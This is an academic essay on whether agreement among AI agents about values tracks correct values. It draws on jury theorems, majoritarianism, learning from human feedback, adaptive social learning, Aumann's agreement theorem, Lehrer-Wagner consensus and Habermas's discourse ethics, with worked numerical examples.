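A working channel would make a model's moral judgments informative, but the model might still not act on them. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes a similar point about people. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane replies that even if Williamson is right, knowing such a truth does not settle what to do. Likewise, many AI agents could agree on a true moral claim without any of them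 giving it weight when choosing how to act.

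## The view that correct values are facts about what people value

Moral realists have to explain how anyone's judgments could depend on moral facts. This dependence is much easier to explain if the world state is a fact about people, such as what a community values, what most of its members prefer, or what they would value after careful thought. People state their values, argue over them, and praise or punish one another because of them, so anyone who pays attention gets evidence about what they value. The accuracy results can then apply to values as they do to any other fact about people, whether or not moral realism is true.

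Goodin and Spiekermann describe two versions of this view. According to *conventionalism*, communities construct their own values, which vary from place to place. The moral norms in force in a community are the moral attitudes that people there generally hold on reflection, so there is a fact about what those norms are. A decision is correct if they recommend it. *Majoritarianism* suits communities without such a consensus, where different answers are correct from the points of view of people with different values. If the community has to adopt a single answer, the correct one is whichever is correct from the majority's point of view, within limits that protect the minority from tyranny.

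For example, if nearly everyone in a town believes that the dead deserve a decent funeral, this convention settles whether the council should pay for the funerals of people who die poor. If 55% of the town would rather have a library and 45% a swimming pool, no convention settles the choice, but the library is still the correct choice under majoritarianism.

A standard that comes from people can still be process-independent, though it may look circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a socially constructed fact is suitable for jury theorems as long as society constructed it before the group makes its decision. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) allows the correct answer to depend on the voters, as long as neither their votes nor the judgments behind those votes cause it to be correct. If a group votes on its own average height, for instance, the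 correct answer depends entirely on the members, yet they could all get it wrong. The view therefore differs from theories on which a group's agreement itself creates the correct answer.

### Voting on what is best for oneself

Under majoritarianism, voters can each choose the option they think is best by their own standards, without knowing what other people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Miller (1986) and List and Spiekermann (2016) conjectured jury theorems for this case. Each voter has their own correct answer and may be mistaken about it. The correct answer for the group is the one that is correct for most members.

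Berndt Rasmussen derives a result of this kind from Condorcet's theorem. Suppose that in a group of *n* voters, $n/2+a$ are better off with option X and the other $n/2-a$ are better off with option Y. Each has a probability of $\tfrac12+b$ of recognising which option is better for them. Members of the majority therefore vote for X with probability $\tfrac12+b$, while members of the minority vote for X only by mistake, with probability $\tfrac12-b$. The average probability of a vote for X is

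$$\frac{(n/2+a)(\tfrac12+b)+(n/2-a)(\tfrac12-b)}{n}=\frac12+\frac{2ab}{n}.$$

This is above one half whenever *a* and *b* are positive. The theorem of Owen and colleagues for voters with unequal competence then implies that a large group of independent voters will almost certainly choose X, provided the majority's share stays clearly above half as the group grows.

For example, suppose that 63 out of 105 voters are better off with X, and that everyone has a 75% chance of judging their own interest correctly. The average probability of a vote for X is 55%, and X wins about 88% of the time. With 1,005 voters and the same 60–40 split, X wins more than 99.9% of the time. X wins much less often when the split is close. If 511 out of 1,001 voters are better off with X, it wins only about 65% of the time, because the minority's correct judgments almost cancel out the majority's.

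The theorem assumes a fixed group, but changing who belongs to the group can change the correct answer. In 2006, about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a congestion charge. Fourteen surrounding municipalities, whose residents often drove into the city, then held their own votes. Berndt Rasmussen notes that about 52.5% of all the votes combined were against the charge. Making the voters more competent could not settle which of the two groups was the right one to consult.

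Majoritarianism also ignores how much people care. In another of Berndt Rasmussen's examples, a pub asks its customers to vote on whether to show football or golf, whether to charge for entry in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. The customers form three equal groups. One is desperate to see the football, another refuses to pay for entry, and the third is allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite. The pub therefore shows golf, charges for entry and allows smoking, and nobody comes. Berndt Rasmussen defends a rule that avoids this by giving people more votes on the questions that affect them more, but someone has to measure how much is at stake for each person.

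### When voters answer different questions

Legislators have opinion polls and expert advisers to tell them what the public values, so they could easily judge this better than chance. Schamberger, who used disagreement between legislatures against the realist version of the theorem, accepts this. His second objection is that many legislators are not trying to report what the public values. Some follow their conscience or their idea of the national interest, and others follow their party. So their votes may be poor evidence of the community's values even if they know what those values are.

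This objection builds on the *mixed-motivation problem*, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised in 1994. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises Wolff's example of people who vote either for their own interests or for the common good. In a version with 100 people, the common good is whatever most of them prefer. Forty prefer option A and sixty prefer option B. In each group, 80% correctly believe that most people prefer B. Those who prefer A vote for what they want, while those who prefer B vote for what they think the community wants.

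| Voters | What they report | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who prefer A | Their own preference | 40 | 0 |
| 60 who prefer B | What they think the community wants | 12 | 48 |
| Total | | 52 | 48 |

Option A wins, although 60 people prefer B and 80 people believe that most of the community does.

Berndt Rasmussen replies that the cause is error rather than mixed motives. If nobody were mistaken about what the community wants, all 60 people who prefer B would vote for it. The same result can occur with a single motive. If everyone votes for their own interest, but 12 of the 60 people who would be better off with B misjudge theirs, A again wins by 52 to 48. Wolff would probably agree that error matters, since Futility Closet quotes him as calling the possibility of mistakes "the key assumption".

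Mixed motives still matter because they can allow mistakes to change the result when there would otherwise be too few to do so. With the same beliefs, B would win by 80 to 20 if everyone reported what they thought the community wanted, and by 60 to 40 if everyone reported their own preference. Berndt Rasmussen's single-motive example also depends on all the mistakes being on one side. If 20% of each camp misjudged their own interest, A would receive 44 votes and lose.

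The problem is worst when people's motives are linked to their preferences. In Wolff's example, the 40 people who prefer A never vote for what the community wants, and the other 60 do so 80% of the time. Average competence is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and a larger electorate with the same habits would be even more likely to choose A. The 60 would have to be right more than five times out of six to bring the average above one half. A simple remedy is to tell everyone which question they are answering, though voters with a stake in the result may ignore this.

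### What people would value on reflection

Schamberger also argues that conventionalism and majoritarianism leave too little room for criticism. If a community's norms forbid same-sex marriage, a conventionalist has to accept that a ban is correct there. Critics can argue that the ban conflicts with the community's other norms, or that its norms have changed, but not that the norms themselves are wrong.

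A common response is to replace people's actual values with the values they would have under better conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine everyone's experiences. The observer is also impartial, calm and consistent, but otherwise an ordinary human being. On this view, a community that disapproves of same-sex marriage could be wrong because its disapproval rests on false beliefs or a failure to imagine other people's lives.

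In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this view for AI, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. It is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. A powerful AI would predict these wishes, act on the ones people would come to share, and hold back where they would still conflict.

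Idealised values provide a process-independent standard, since they depend on what people are like now and how they would develop through reflection, not on what a group of AI agents concludes about them. However, nobody has ever completed that reflection, so nobody can observe what people would value after it.

Suppose that most people think it is acceptable to eat meat. One hypothesis is that they would still think so after full reflection, and another is that they would change their minds. If current surveys, laws and shopping habits are equally likely under both hypotheses, the divergence between the hypotheses is zero, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Current opinion may still be some guide to reflective opinion. But if the two match on 80% of questions, even a group that measured current opinion perfectly and treated it as the answer would be wrong about people's reflective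 values on the other 20%.

Better evidence would come from people who have done some of the learning and reflection. Researchers could give people accurate information about farming, let them hear the best arguments on each side, and see whether their opinions change and stay changed. The results would be informative only if a little reflection moves people in the same direction as a lot of reflection. People might move one way after a week and back again after ten years.

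People might also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. A group would then have no single end point to discover unless someone specified the order. Yudkowsky's proposal would leave such questions open, because it acts only on wishes that agree.

### Human values as a target for AI

If correct values are facts about what people value, a model gets evidence about them from its training text, the feedback it receives and its live contact with people.

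Human writing contains a vast record of what people praise, condemn and regret. Each document depends on its writer's values, as a private signal should. But the record overrepresents people who write a lot, and it mixes communities and periods with different values. In the Moral Machine survey, for example, people in different countries had different priorities about whose lives a self-driving car should save. A model that learns the average of this writing may not learn the values of any actual community.

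Human feedback is more direct. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a developer uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score *r*. A standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The developer then trains the AI model to produce answers with high scores. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, A's score will be about 0.41 higher. This could, for example, be because everyone is nearly indifferent and chooses A slightly more often, or because 60% of people feel strongly that A is better while 40% feel just as strongly that it is worse. Unless the data show who made each choice, the comparisons cannot be used to distinguish these cases, so they do not satisfy identifiability for this question.

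Raters' feedback may also reflect a mix of motivations. Some raters may choose the answer they like best, others the one they think most users would like, and others the one that best fits the developer's instructions. A reward model that treats all these choices alike combines answers to different questions. Ratings can also reward flattery that the raters would not endorse on reflection.

After training, both of these sources usually stop providing new evidence to the model. It keeps what it learned, but its parameters generally stay fixed until the developer releases an update. The developer can collect new writing and feedback for the next version, and the current model may be able to search for recent writing, although other AI models produced some of it. Users can still object to what an agent does, explain what they wanted, or describe how a decision affected them, and the agent can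 ask them about these things. The agent may lose what it learns this way when the conversation ends, unless it keeps a memory or passes the information on.

Agents also have less live contact with people when they talk mainly to one another. Their messages can spread what some of them already know about people, but contain no new evidence unless some agent in the network is still hearing from people. In the social learning model, one such agent is enough for the group to learn the truth eventually, as long as it can influence the others, but this may take a very long time. In one of the earlier coin examples, a lone agent needed about 32 signals to become confident. A group in which all agents have equal influence, but only one in a thousand receives signals, would need about 32,000 rounds.

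### A target that moves

Over that length of time, people's values may change. The convergence theorem for social learning assumes that the true state stays the same, and agents that follow the standard method are slow to notice when it changes. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, simulated ten agents that receive signals about whether the weather will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. The true state changed from sunny to rainy at step 200. The agent they tracked began to change its beliefs only at around step 350. It first concluded that the weather would be cloudy, and it did not settle on rain until around step 550.

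The delay happens because the agents keep growing more confident. Suppose each signal adds an average of *x* to the log-odds in favour of the true hypothesis over its only rival. After *T* rounds, the log-odds are about *Tx*. If the rival then becomes true, each new signal subtracts an average of *x*, so the agents need about *T* more rounds just to return to even odds. If people's values stayed the same for ten years and then changed, agents with a steady supply of signals would need about ten more years to stop favouring the old values.

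Bordignon and colleagues solve this by making old evidence fade. Their agents give a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, to the latest signal and a weight of 1 − δ to their previous belief:

$$\psi_k(\theta)\;\propto\;\mu_k(\theta)^{1-\delta}\,L_k(z_k\mid\theta)^{\delta}.$$

They then combine their beliefs with their neighbours' as before. With this rule, the log-odds level off near *x* instead of growing without limit. After a change, the average log-odds return to zero in about 0.69/δ rounds, however long the old state lasted. That is about 7 rounds if δ is 0.1, and about 69 if δ is 0.01.

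This speed reduces accuracy. Because old evidence fades, the agents never become certain, and they always have some chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis. Bordignon and colleagues prove that, for small δ, this chance shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Phi/\delta}$, where Φ is positive and depends on how informative the group's signals are. Halving δ doubles the recovery time but roughly squares the probability of error, so a 1 in 100 chance of error becomes something like 1 in 10,000. A larger group can improve accuracy without losing speed. If ten agents have equal influence and receive equally informative, independent signals, Φ is ten times as large as for one agent.

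These results still require identifiability, and the state has to stay the same for longer than the agents take to recover. Agents can do better if they also know how the state tends to change. In simulations from *Distributed Bayesian Learning of Dynamic States* (2022), a method that uses this knowledge tracks a changing state significantly better than adaptive social learning. For values, it might help to know how people's priorities tend to shift as their country becomes richer.

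Adaptive agents also need a continuing supply of signals. If the signals stop, standard agents keep their confidence even when it is years out of date, while adaptive agents gradually lose theirs. With δ at 0.01, a group that agrees on odds of 100 to 1 falls to 10 to 1 after about 69 rounds without evidence, and to about 3 to 1 after another 69. The lower confidence better reflects the loss of contact with people, but the agents still cannot find out what people have come to value.

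### When agents change what people value

Adaptive social learning assumes that the agents observe changes in the world state without causing them. AI agents that advise millions of people may well influence what those people value. If so, the agents' views can come to match people's values because people have adopted those views.

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents how much people value privacy compared with convenience. People start at $v_0$, and the agents agree on an estimate $c_0$. In each round, the agents move a fraction δ of the way towards what people currently value, and people move a fraction η of the way towards the agents' estimate. If both fractions are small, the two sides end up at

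$$\frac{\delta v_0+\eta c_0}{\delta+\eta}.$$

Suppose people start at 0.4 and the agents mistakenly estimate 0.8. If the agents have no influence on people, η is zero and the agents correct their mistake and end up at 0.4. If each side moves towards the other at the same speed, they meet at 0.6. If people move three times as fast as the agents, they meet at 0.7, closer to the agents' original mistake. In all three cases, the agents' final estimate matches what people value by then, so a survey would show that the agents were perfectly accurate.

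This is DeGroot averaging with two participants, the population and the group of agents, so the outcome depends partly on the agents' starting values. If the agents adapt faster, the two converge closer to people's original values, but the standard still depends on the process. If the agents' signals show only what people value now, the agents also cannot tell how much of the change they caused.

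One solution is to define the target as what people valued on a particular date, before the agents had much influence. But this would count every later change as a mistake, even when people had sensibly changed their minds because an agent told them something true. The target could instead be what people would value if agents influenced them only in legitimate ways. Someone would then have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, which is itself a question about values. Also, nobody could directly observe what people would have valued under those conditions.

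Developers could get some evidence by comparing people who use AI a lot with similar people who rarely use it. If the heavy users' values moved towards the agents' consensus and the other group's did not, the agents would be the likely cause. This comparison would become less reliable as AI spread, because even people who never used it would live among people who did.

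## The view that impartial agents should agree on values even without a known truth

Some argue that reasonable people who talk honestly should end up agreeing about values as well as facts, even if nobody knows the correct answer or whether there is one. Their premise is that a reasonable person does not favour an opinion merely because it is their own. Unlike moral realists and those who look for correct values in what people value, they do not name a world state for agents to discover. The argument has two main forms, one based on Aumann's theorem about people who share a prior and the other on DeGroot averaging.

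### Giving one's own values no extra weight

In Aumann's coin example, the person who saw heads gives up an estimate of 2/3 after learning that the other person saw tails, because each toss counts equally no matter who saw it. In *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, Taylor and Bosworth (2020) argue that politics calls for the same impartiality about values. They build on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks should justify the basic rules of society to one another with reasons that all reasonable people can accept.

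Taylor and Bosworth call someone who meets Aumann's standard a Good Bayesian, and someone who gives their own interests and values no extra weight in public debate a Good Liberal. They argue that two people who are both would agree about policy. If they disagreed about facts, at least one would be favouring their own evidence. If they disagreed about interests or values, at least one would be favouring their own. The only other possibility is that one suspects the other of favouritism, and common knowledge of everyone's impartiality and honesty rules that out.

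Impartial agents can still want different things and hold different ideals. A manufacturer can want a tariff that raises prices for consumers, but the manufacturer and the consumer have to agree on whether the tariff is justified given both their interests. Similarly, a libertarian and a socialist can keep their ideals, but they have to agree on how much redistribution would be a fair compromise between their values.

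This leaves open what makes a compromise fair. Rawls suggested imagining that people choose the rules behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing how rich or talented they will be. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar veil to argue that rational people who had forgotten everything they had learned would all choose the same prior. This shared device makes the parallel between evidence and values attractive, but Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose. Harsanyi thought they would want the highest average welfare, while Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst-off. Hiding people's circumstances from them removes one source of bias, but it does not settle how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

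### Agreeing on the facts and choosing differently

Suppose a town is considering a night curfew during an epidemic. The curfew will save 100 lives if it works and none if it does not. Maya and Leo both start out thinking these outcomes are equally likely. Maya reads a study whose result is six times as likely if curfews work, so her probability that the curfew will work rises to 6/7, or about 86%. Leo reads an independent study whose result is twice as likely if curfews do not work, so his probability falls to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. The combined odds are 6 × ½, or 3 to 1, so both now put the probability at 75% and expect the curfew to save 75 lives.

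Maya thinks the town's loss of liberty would be as bad as 50 deaths, and Leo thinks it would be as bad as 120. Maya therefore values the curfew at 75 − 50 = 25 lives and supports it, while Leo values it at 75 − 120 = −45 and opposes it. More evidence could not change Leo's mind, because he would value even a curfew that was certain to work at 100 − 120 = −20.

Aumann's theorem is about the probabilities people give to an event, and 50 and 120 are not probabilities. To apply the theorem, one has to turn them into beliefs. One could suppose that there is a true rate of exchange between liberty and lives, that it is either 50 or 120, and that Maya and Leo both start by giving each possibility a probability of one half, which would be a *common prior over values*. Their convictions would then be evidence about the true rate. If people are twice as likely to hold a conviction when it is correct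 as when it is not, Maya's conviction and Leo's cancel out. Both return to one half and use the average rate of 85, which gives the curfew a value of −10, so both now oppose it.

This restores agreement, but only by assuming a world state (the true rate) and private signals that depend on it, and the argument from impartiality was supposed to work without either. If the convictions carry no information about the true rate, Maya and Leo still agree on 85, because they started there. If their common prior had given 50 a probability of 90%, they would have agreed on 57, and both would have supported the curfew.

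Another option is to drop the true rate and have impartial people average the rates everyone actually holds, which also gives 85. But if a third resident with a rate of 40 moves to town, the average falls to 70 and all three should support the curfew. The new average may well be the fair compromise for three people, but nobody has learned anything about how bad it is to lose one's liberty.

One can also insist that rational people start with the same values, but then their agreement is already part of the assumption.

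### Reasonable disagreement about the good

Bosworth and Taylor (2020), in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, use Aumann's theorem to put pressure on Rawls. He held that reasonable people may never agree on what makes a life good, and that they can nevertheless agree on principles of justice. Bosworth and Taylor ask why ideal reasoners who can manage the second agreement would not also manage the first. They list five conditions for the theorem:

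1. The people had the same prior at some point.
2. Communicating and updating cost nothing.
3. People state their views sincerely, clearly and fairly precisely.
4. The claims in question can be true or false.
5. The claims are not *indexical*, meaning that their content does not depend on who is speaking, as it does with "I" or "here".

Defending Rawls requires one of these to hold for debates about justice and fail for debates about the good. Bosworth and Taylor argue that the first four do not differ in this way. Complexity does not justify disagreement, for instance, because a utilitarian only has to tell a religious believer a degree of belief, not explain a whole philosophy. They cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proved that the number of messages two ideal reasoners need to come within ε of each other grows roughly as 1/ε², however much each knows. Ambiguity, if anything,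 is worse in politics. In Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement, unionists took "giving up violence" to mean that Sinn Féin had agreed to decommission weapons, which it had not.

People's views of the good differ most obviously because they grew up with different priors. Bosworth and Taylor rely on Robin Hanson's argument that rational people should consider where their priors came from. If you learned that an experiment on your brain had caused your firm belief that fleas sing, you should give up that belief. Similarly, if you took your idea of a good life from your parents, you need some reason to think they were better guides than other people's parents. Bosworth and Taylor suggest giving more weight to views that arose where debate was free than to views that captives learned from their captors.

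But this requires them to know which origins lead to true beliefs about the good. Free debate helps people find out facts because facts leave evidence that someone can bring up. Street and the realists disagree about whether it also works for basic values. If Street is right that natural selection shaped everyone's basic values without regard to their truth, every prior has a suspect origin, and a rule that favours the least suspect prior gives little reason to prefer one over another.

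That leaves indexicality. If I say "I live in the United Kingdom", you learn where I live, but you don't conclude that you live there too. Bosworth and Taylor propose treating basic claims about the good the same way. If you ask someone why recessions are bad, they may say that recessions cause unemployment. If you ask why unemployment is bad, they may say that it makes people less satisfied with their lives. If you keep asking, they will eventually answer that satisfaction with life just is good. If this answer expresses the speaker's own basic standard, you can accept it as true of them without adopting it. You and the speaker should still agree on whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, and on whether unemployment is bad if dissatisfaction is.

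This proposal saves Rawls's position, but it gives up the idea that impartial agents should agree on basic values, and it removes any reason to treat such agreement as evidence. If a million people say that they live in the United Kingdom, that is no evidence about where you live. Bosworth and Taylor admit that few people see their own values this way, since a Christian will usually think that a Muslim's basic beliefs are mistaken, rather than true for Muslims. If most people are right, and claims about the good are ordinary claims whose truth doesn't depend on who makes them, the theorem applies to them again. But as Bosworth and Taylor point out, the theorem does not guarantee that what people agree on is true.

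### What agents have to know about one another

Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four assumptions in the proof of Aumann's theorem beyond a shared prior and commonly known posteriors. The agents must commonly know which prior they share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they only update on truths. Weakening any of these can allow two people with the same prior to keep disagreeing.

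In one of Lederman's examples, two agents, Evens and Odds, assess the probability that a die roll is even. Evens learns which pair the number belongs to (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6), while Odds learns only whether it is low (1–3) or high (4–6). Evens always has the prior that all six numbers are equally likely, and so answers 1/2. Odds has the same prior if the roll is low, and answers 1/3 because one of the three low numbers is even. If the roll is high, Odds has a different prior, on which 5 is four times as likely as any other number. Given a high roll, 4 and 6 then each have probability 1/6, so Odds again answers 1/3.

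So whatever the die shows, Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3, and this is common knowledge from the start. Suppose the die shows 1. The two then have the same prior and each knows what the other thinks, but they still disagree, because it is not common knowledge that they have the same prior. Odds cannot rule out a 3, and if the die showed 3, Evens could not rule out a 4, in which case Odds would have the other prior.

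Common knowledge of this kind is a demanding requirement for values. Two people who both care about suffering and liberty would each have to know exactly how the other initially weighed them, know that the other knew, and so on. Copies of one AI model that know they are copies might come closer, but they would have common knowledge only that they shared a starting point, which might not be a good one.

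Taylor and Bosworth think a lack of trust may explain much real political disagreement. In 1960, 4% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans in the United States said they would be displeased if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010, the figures were 33% and 49%. If people believe that only their own side is honest and impartial, they will update on what its members think and ignore everyone else. Opinions should then converge within each party while the parties move apart. Each party would see its members increasingly agree, but where the parties' unanimous views contradicted each other, at least one would be false.

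### Respect as a reason to average

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner proposed a route to agreement that needs no shared prior. In *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), they took the equation for DeGroot averaging and interpreted the weight $w_{ij}$ as the respect that person *i* has for person *j* as a judge of the question. They argued that anyone who claims to respect another person's judgment but refuses to move towards it at all is in effect giving that person a weight of zero. To be consistent, people who respect one another have to average their judgments, and as long as that respect remains, they have to keep averaging until they reach a consensus. Lehrer and Wagner meant this to cover utilities and the division of resources as well as probabilities.

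Land and water planners often score each plan on several criteria, weight the scores and add them up. The weights express values, such as how much wildlife matters compared with income, and the people involved rarely agree on them. In *A formal model for consensus and negotiation in environmental management* (2006), Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Lisa Markovchick-Nicholls used Lehrer and Wagner's model to arrive at a single set of weights.

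Suppose an ecologist, a farmer and a councillor have to decide what to do with a river. Each divides the total weight between wildlife and farm income.

| Person | Respect for ecologist | Respect for farmer | Respect for councillor | Initial weight on wildlife | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecologist | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.584 |
| Farmer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.560 |
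| Councillor | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.572 |

The ecologist has half of the long-run influence and the other two have a quarter each, so the group settles on a weight of 0.575 for wildlife. If a plan to restore the wetlands scores 80 for wildlife and 30 for farm income, while an irrigation plan scores 30 and 90, the wetlands plan wins by 58.75 to 55.5.

The result depends on how much the others respect the ecologist. If the farmer and the councillor each gave the ecologist 0.2 and kept the difference for themselves, all three would have equal influence. The group would settle at 0.5, and the irrigation plan would win by 60 to 55. The farmer may have chosen 0.4 because the ecologist knows more about wetlands. That is a good reason to defer to the ecologist about whether the plan would bring back the herons, but a much weaker reason to defer about how many herons are worth a farmer's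 lost income. The method uses the same number for both.

People may also be reluctant to rate their colleagues. Regan and colleagues suggested calculating respect from how close people's positions are. If respect is one minus the gap between two people's initial weights, rescaled so that the respect each person assigns adds up to one, the councillor gets about 36% of the influence and the other two get about 32% each, because the councillor's initial weight lies between theirs. Closeness can help a group reach a settlement, but it doesn't measure insight.

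In *Right Decisions or Happy Decision-makers?* (2007), two of the same researchers, with Katie Steele and Mark Burgman, distinguish whether a decision is right from whether the group is happy with it. They favour Lehrer and Wagner's method in many settings, because each member can see the result as following from their own opinions and their own respect for others. But they warn against insisting on consensus where there is no fact of the matter. In conservation planning, the chance that a species will die out is a fact, and averaging the estimates of competent experts may well bring a group closer to it. But there may be no fact about how much weight the farmer's interests deserve. If there isn't, the farmer who moves from 0.2 to 0.575 has made a concession rather than corrected a mistake, and an open vote or a negotiation would at least record that someone had lost.

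Even on questions of fact, the argument for averaging is strongest in the first round. Once the farmer has taken account of the ecologist's view, the farmer needs a new reason to move further towards it, and the ecologist has not produced any new evidence. Repeated averaging brings the group to a consensus, but it can count the same opinion several times.

### Agreement as a target for AI alignment

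The computer scientist Aran Nayebi has applied ideas from this tradition to AI. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI agents have to reach agreement. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, presents a later version of the analysis. There are *N* agents and *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective is a function $f_j$ that gives every possible state of affairs a score between 0 and 1. The agents do not know which state is the actual one, and they have different information and different priors. They exchange messages until, for every objective and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

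$$\bigl|\,E_i[f_j]-E_k[f_j]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

with a probability above 1 − δ. Here $E_i[f_j]$ is the score that agent *i* expects, given its own prior and what it has learned. If ε is 0.05, two agents that expect an answer to score 0.82 and 0.86 on privacy count as agreeing.

In Nayebi's procedure, the agents do not need to start with a common prior. They exchange messages that rule out possible states until a single prior could account for everyone's remaining beliefs. They all adopt that prior and continue from there. They choose it because it fits their beliefs, and the procedure does not check whether it is a good guide to the world.

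The main result is a limit on how cheaply any group can do this. For some objectives and priors, every possible method of communication requires at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The logarithm reflects the cost of precision: it takes about 3.3 bits to specify a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.1, and about 6.6 bits to within 0.01. The factor $N^2$ grows like the number of pairs of agents. Going from 10 objectives, 5 agents and a tolerance of 0.1 to 100 objectives, 50 agents and a tolerance of 0.01 therefore multiplies the bound by 10 × 100 × 2 = 2,000. This holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power and reason perfectly. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, and recommends looking for a small set of values on which people can reach consensus.

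The limit concerns the resources needed to reach agreement, and agreeing in this sense does not make the agents' values correct. The condition compares the agents' expectations with one another, not with the actual state's score. If an answer would actually score 0.2 on privacy but every agent expects 0.9, they still meet the condition perfectly.

The model also takes the objectives as given. All the agents use the same scoring functions and differ only in their beliefs about the state. Maya and Leo agree on how many lives the curfew would save and how much freedom it would take away, so they could satisfy the condition for both lives and liberty and still choose differently. Someone could add the trade-off between the two as a further objective, but would first have to write down how to score it, which means choosing a rate, such as 50 or 120. In a talk on this work in June 2026, Nayebi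 listed what the values should be as a separate question from how to get AI systems to act on them.

Agreement means more if some of the agents are people and their judgments set the standard. Nayebi's 2025 version defines safety relative to what humans prefer, so an AI agent whose expectations are within ε of a person's is, by definition, accurate to within ε. But the agreement condition is symmetrical, so the group also meets it if the people move towards the AI agents, which could happen if the agents influence people's values.

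The advice to pick a small set of values favours values that are easy to agree on, which need not be correct. A widely shared prejudice can be as easy to agree on as a widely shared insight.

Impartiality gives agents a reason to treat one another's opinions as they treat their own, and under strong conditions this leads them to a shared position. Agreement can be valuable in itself, since some decisions, such as whether a town imposes a curfew, have to be made jointly, and people may accept a fair compromise more readily than a defeat. But two equally impartial groups can start from different values and settle on opposite ones. Taylor and Bosworth discuss a version of this problem when they ask what a would-be impartial person should do in a partisan world. They write that joining a smaller community of people who trust one another may help, but only if that community's standards track truth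 and value well enough. Otherwise its members may radicalise one another.

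## The view that there is no independent answer to converge on

Some philosophers deny that a shared position on values can be correct or incorrect independently of how people settle on it. On one view, values become correct when people agree on them in the right way. On another, value judgments express attitudes or settle conventions, so people who pool them are compromising or coordinating. On either view, there is no standard of correctness independent of the process, and so no world state of the kind the accuracy results assume.

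### Correctness created by agreement

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished two ways a procedure can relate to a just outcome. A criminal trial is meant to establish whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a careful trial can get this wrong. Condorcet's theorem fits cases of this kind. By contrast, in what Rawls called *pure procedural justice*, there is no independent test of the outcome, and whatever a fair procedure produces is fair.

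Rawls used gambling as an example. If two friends start with £100 each, make a series of fair bets, and end up with £130 and £70, that division is fair, and the reverse would have been just as fair. Nobody can tell this from the amounts alone, because the same division would be unfair if one friend had simply taken £30 from the other. Rawls wanted principles of justice to have a similar status, so that whatever people would agree on behind the veil of ignorance is just because the conditions of their choice are fair.

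In *Communicative Ethics*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) rejects the idea that moral statements report an order of moral facts. He proposes that a norm is valid when everyone it affects could accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences of everyone following it. People must discuss the norm under four conditions: nobody with a relevant contribution is left out, everyone has an equal chance to speak, they mean what they say, and they are persuaded only by the better argument.

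Habermas thinks that moral validity resembles truth, except that agreement reached through good discussion helps to make a norm valid, as when the villagers who use a bridge agree that they should all share the cost of repairs. If engineers agree after an equally good discussion that the bridge is safe, their agreement is a sign that it is safe but doesn't make it safe.

Agreement is not evidence of correctness if it is what creates the correctness. Two chess players who agree to a draw have drawn the game, and it would be odd to ask whether they were mistaken about that. Their agreement may be some evidence that the position was balanced, but whether it was balanced doesn't depend on their agreement. Similarly, if a thousand agents make a norm valid by agreeing on it, agreeing on a different norm would have made that one valid instead. An observer who learns what they decided learns which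 norm is valid, but gets no reason to think the agents are good at discovering anything.

The view also applies to only some values. Habermas separates moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, about what makes a life good. He expects people in a plural society to keep giving different answers to the ethical ones.

### Agreement that an actual group could miss

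Under Habermas's principle, a norm is valid only if everyone *could* accept it, whether or not any group has accepted it. A committee may leave people out, run short of time or give in to a bully, but its conclusion does not change what everyone could accept under ideal conditions. What everyone could accept could therefore serve as a world state, and people's knowledge of how a norm would affect them could serve as their private signals.

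This makes actual agreement evidence again, though often weak evidence, because the standard requires everyone's acceptance. Suppose one in a hundred of the people a norm affects has an objection that would survive any amount of discussion. The norm is then invalid, but a random panel of 50 people has about a 61% chance of including none of these objectors, in which case it may well approve the norm unanimously. With a panel of 300, that chance falls to about 5%.

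Some of the people affected, such as those not yet born, can never take part in the discussion. So Habermas allows participants to argue on behalf of others by imagining themselves in their place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. AI agents could do this too, but their agreement would be informative only if they could anticipate the objections the absent people would raise.

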